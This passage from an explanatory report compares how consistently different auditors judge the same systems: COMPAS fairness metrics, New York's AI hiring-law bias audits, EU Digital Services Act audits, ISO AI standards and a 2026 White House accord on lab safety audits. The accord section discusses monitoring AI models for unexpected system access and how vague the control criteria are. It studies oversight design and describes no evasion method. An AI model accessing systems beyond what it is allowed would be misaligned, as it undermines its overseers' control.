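| Reoffended, scored medium or high | 1,369 | 505 |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share scored medium or high | 45% | 23% |
| Of those scored medium or high, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, both calculated correctly but disagreed about whether the tool was biased. ProPublica said it was, because black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a medium or high score (45% against 23%). Northpointe replied that a score should mean the same for everyone, and that it nearly did, since 63% of black and 59% of white defendants with medium or high scores went on to reoffend.

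No adjustment to the tool could have satisfied both, because 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants in the data reoffended. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 how the measures depend on one another. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of people with medium or high scores who reoffend, and *s* the share of reoffenders who get such scores. The share of non-reoffenders who get them is then

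*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*.

If *v* and *s* are both 0.6 for both groups, the formula gives 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Unless the tool is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate, the two percentages can be equal only if *v* or *s* differs between the groups.

The published data also allowed the economist Matias Barenstein to find a mistake in 2019. ProPublica had wrongly kept some reoffenders whose two-year period wasn't complete, although it had correctly excluded people in the same position who had not reoffended. This raised the overall rate of reoffending in the data from 36% to 45%, and it also raised the figures that Northpointe relied on. ProPublica's false positive rates of 45% and 23% did not change, because they count only people who did not reoffend. The open data couldn't settle which definition of fairness to use.

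### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 specifies what auditors must measure. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. For each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, the auditor reports the share of applicants selected or, if the tool gives scores, the share who score above the median. The auditor also reports each group's impact ratio, which is its share divided by that of the group with the highest share.

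The law leaves much of the audit unspecified. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that auditors decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They may exclude historical data, such as a particular period, if the report discloses this. The law also sets no pass mark. For scoring tools, the measure may not match how the employer uses the scores. The CV tool forwards applicants who score above 60, so it could place equal shares of men and women above the median and still forward far fewer women.

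Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because they might not use such a tool, might have decided theirs was exempt, or might have put the report where the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether an employer complied.

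Nearly all the ratios in the published reports were above the usual rule-of-thumb threshold of 0.8, but employers with bad results may have kept them private, which would make the published results better than those of the tools in general.

### What 116 New York audits show

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every New York bias audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible if every group is compared with the most successful one. This generally happened because auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison.

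An invented example shows how much this matters:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Rate | Ratio to group A | Ratio to group C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| B | 500 | 120 | 24% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| C | 20 | 8 | 40% | 1.33 | 1.00 |

Group C has the highest rate, but it makes up only 1.3% of the applicants, and the law lets auditors leave out groups below 2%. If the auditor ignores C when choosing the comparison group, group B's ratio is 0.80, which just meets the rule of thumb. Including C lowers the ratio to 0.60, a figure based on eight people. Either choice might be reasonable, as long as the auditor states it in the report.

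The data varied even more than the formula. About 75% of the reports used records of real applicants, and 16% used "test data", which the law permits when there are too few real records. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell which kind the rest used. In at least one case, the test data consisted of scores from a random number generator. Such an audit is reproducible, but it contains no information about how the tool treats anyone. Auditors may also pool applicants from several employers, so the audit on a company's website may include few or none of its own applicants.

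Most of the audits (83%) also lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could change each ratio. For example, if a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.80. If another 25 applicants did not state their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 40/125, or 32%, and the ratio would be 0.64. If all 25 were women whom it selected, the ratio would be 1.04. In audits that reported the number of missing answers, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the least favourable assumption, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is extreme. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data resembled the others.

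A second team can usually recalculate the ratios from the published counts, which is worth doing because some reports gave a selection rate that did not equal the number selected divided by the number of applicants. The team can rarely reproduce more than that. Many reports did not identify the job, and comparing 2023 with 2024 was difficult because the reports lacked version numbers to show whether a tool had changed. Some employers or auditors overwrote the old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues had to drop one report because it disappeared before they could check their data against it. They published their own dataset and code, which makes their study easier to reproduce than most of the audits it covers.

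### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law provides one of the few direct comparisons between two sets of reviewers. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, reviewed the audits that 32 companies had posted and found one problem. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that a review of the same 32 companies had found at least 17 potential problems. The figures come from the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

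If each of those 17 problems concerned a different company, the reviewers agreed on at most 16 of the 32 companies, and kappa was no higher than about 0.06. Kappa could have been higher if some companies had several problems. The comptroller's staff also found only potential violations, so they may have been too strict in some cases. Still, both sets of reviewers read public documents and applied the same law, which should be much easier than auditing the tools themselves.

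The comptroller attributed the difference largely to procedure. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has agreed to most of the recommendations, including written procedures and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. The review also criticised how the city handles complaints, because 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the department. Since enforcement had depended on complaints, a low number of known violations is weak evidence of how many employers comply.

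### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The audits cover far more than AI, but they include the algorithms that recommend posts and videos. Unlike New York, the EU prescribes how auditors should work and report. The European Commission says its rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), cover procedural steps, methods and report templates.

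For each obligation, the auditor concludes that the platform complies, complies with comments, or does not comply, according to a summary by EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. If the platform does not comply, the auditor must advise it on how to improve. The platform must publish the report within three months of the end of the audit.

The template makes the reports fairly easy to navigate, so readers at least know where to look for how an auditor checked a particular obligation, which they don't in most New York reports. In EY's audit of YouTube, more than 120 pages describe the tests and conclusions for each obligation. Further appendices contain the completed template, the agreement between EY and Google, and an analysis of the risk that the auditors would miss something. The report that X (2025) published is shorter, at 86 pages, but it also lists the test procedures with their timing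 and results.

The rules still leave auditors a lot of freedom in choosing tests and thresholds. For instance, the DSA requires platforms to handle reports of illegal content in a timely manner. One auditor might require a decision within two days in 95% of cases, while another might accept the platform's own target of a week. If a platform decides 90% of cases within two days and 99% within a week, it fails the first audit and passes the second.

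*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) found inconsistent methods and technical depth in a small set of first-round audits of social media platforms by EY and KPMG. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined audit reports on 19 platforms and search engines and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors checked the labelling of paid influencer posts and attributes the differences to a lack of clear guidance and shared benchmarks. It adds that most of the audit firms come from financial and sustainability auditing, which doesn't necessarily prepare them to judge how a platform works.

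The overall verdicts look much more consistent than the tests. According to Gjorgjiev (2026), every report from the 2024 round except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, as did most of those from 2025, when 19 of 23 services received negative opinions. But a single failed obligation is enough to make the overall opinion negative. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* reports that, on average, auditors judged companies to have met more than 85% of the requirements in the first round. If two auditors each picked one of 19 platforms at random for a positive opinion and gave the rest negative ones, they would still agree about 90% of the time. A useful comparison would therefore need to look at each obligation separately.

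Even that comparison is weak because each platform has only one auditor per round. If EY passes YouTube and KPMG fails TikTok on the same obligation, the reason could be the platform, the auditor or both. Just three firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). EY alone audited five social media platforms (Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat), according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). Comparing these five reports would show differences between platforms under the same auditor, but it would not reveal EY's own habits, because all five reports share them.

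X changed its auditor between the rounds, but comparing the two audits doesn't isolate the auditor's effect, because the period under review also changed and X may have altered its practices in the meantime. Two firms auditing the same platform for the same months, at least on a few obligations, would better show how much the results depend on the auditor.

Some of the comparisons come from audit firms. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the 23 reports of the second round. KPMG had audited TikTok in the first round, so it has an interest in how this market develops and how its work looks next to its competitors'.

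### What standards for auditors make uniform

Another way to make audits more consistent is to regulate the auditors. *ISO/IEC 42001*, from 2023, sets requirements for an *AI management system*, the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. Independent certifiers audit organisations against it. *ISO/IEC 42006*, from 2025, sets requirements for these certifiers, adding to an older standard that covers certifiers of all kinds of management system. National accreditation bodies check the certifiers, partly by watching them at work.

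These standards settle some questions and leave others to the organisation or the auditor:

| Question | What the standards say |
|---|---|
| Who may audit? | Certifiers need staff with defined knowledge of AI, and may not certify a management system on which they recently gave advice |
| How does the audit proceed? | A review of documents and readiness, then an audit of how the system works in practice, yearly checks, and recertification after three years |
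| Which controls apply? | There is a list of 38, but the organisation selects the ones it needs and justifies any it leaves out |
| Which tests should auditors run on a model? | Nothing specific |
| What result counts as a failure? | The organisation sets its own objectives and limits |

Suppose two vendors sell CV screening tools, and each tool forwards applicants with one set of names at a rate 3.5 percentage points higher than applicants with another set. One vendor's limit for this gap is 2 points and the other's is 10, so the first has to deal with the gap under its own procedures, while the second can leave it alone. Both vendors could hold a valid certificate, and a second certifier might well reach the same decision about each. The certificates would show that both vendors manage their AI in an orderly way, but not that they treat applicants the same.

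The standards are still useful. A vendor with a working management system is more likely to have the records a technical audit needs, and rules on competence and conflicts of interest remove some of the reasons two auditors might differ. But the standards would not have prevented most of the differences between the New York audits, which came from the choice of data and comparison groups.

A newer scheme from the American accountants' institute, AICPA, and the company AIUC adds technical tests. It combines SOC 2, a common type of report on a company's controls, with AIUC-1, a certification that includes tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, considers it promising but adds that better methods can't guarantee credible results without competent, independent assessors.

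### The White House accord

The most capable models will soon have more auditors, but it isn't yet clear what these auditors will do. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The two-page accord describes four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Companies monitor what their models can do and how they behave, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

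The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcement, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It also had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. (The December list names SpaceX instead of xAI, its AI division.) Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out the dates, which appear below with the main questions they leave open:

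| Commitment | Date | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | How independent the team must be of the people who build the models |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, what access the auditor gets, and when the work must be finished |
| Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | Which tests would show that a control works |
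| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | Whether the six companies will use the same standards and thresholds |
| Hold a meeting of the independent board committee | 31 January 2027, as an aim | What evidence the committee must see, and what the public will learn |

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the controls are partly meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". For an auditor, this is about as vague as "the tool is fair", because it leaves open how many attempts to test, with which tools, and whether one unauthorised login in a million runs would be a failure.

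The order of the deadlines makes this worse, because the companies have to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls. Some auditors may therefore agree on a scope and a price before they know the criteria. The companies also write those standards themselves, so two companies could receive equally favourable reports even if one's controls were audited against a demanding standard and the other's against a lax one.

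Desai mainly criticizes the accord for not defining who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, defined criteria and independent reviews of the assessors' work. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an opinion article by an auditor at another firm, A-LIGN, makes a similar case for rules, arguing that a credible market protects good auditors from being undercut by bad ones.

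Both critics have a commercial interest. Desai runs Schellman, which offers accredited AI assurance, and firms like Schellman and A-LIGN would benefit from rules that kept out cheaper or less qualified competitors. That interest doesn't make the criticism wrong, since anyone can read the two pages and see that the definitions are missing, but it is a reason to be cautious about the remedy. Accreditation would help with independence and competence, but as with ISO/IEC 42006, it wouldn't determine which tests auditors run or what result counts as a failure.

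The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so they could still settle those questions together. They could also test cheaply how well their auditors agree by asking two of the newly hired firms to judge the same 50 controls at one company before either sees the other's answers.
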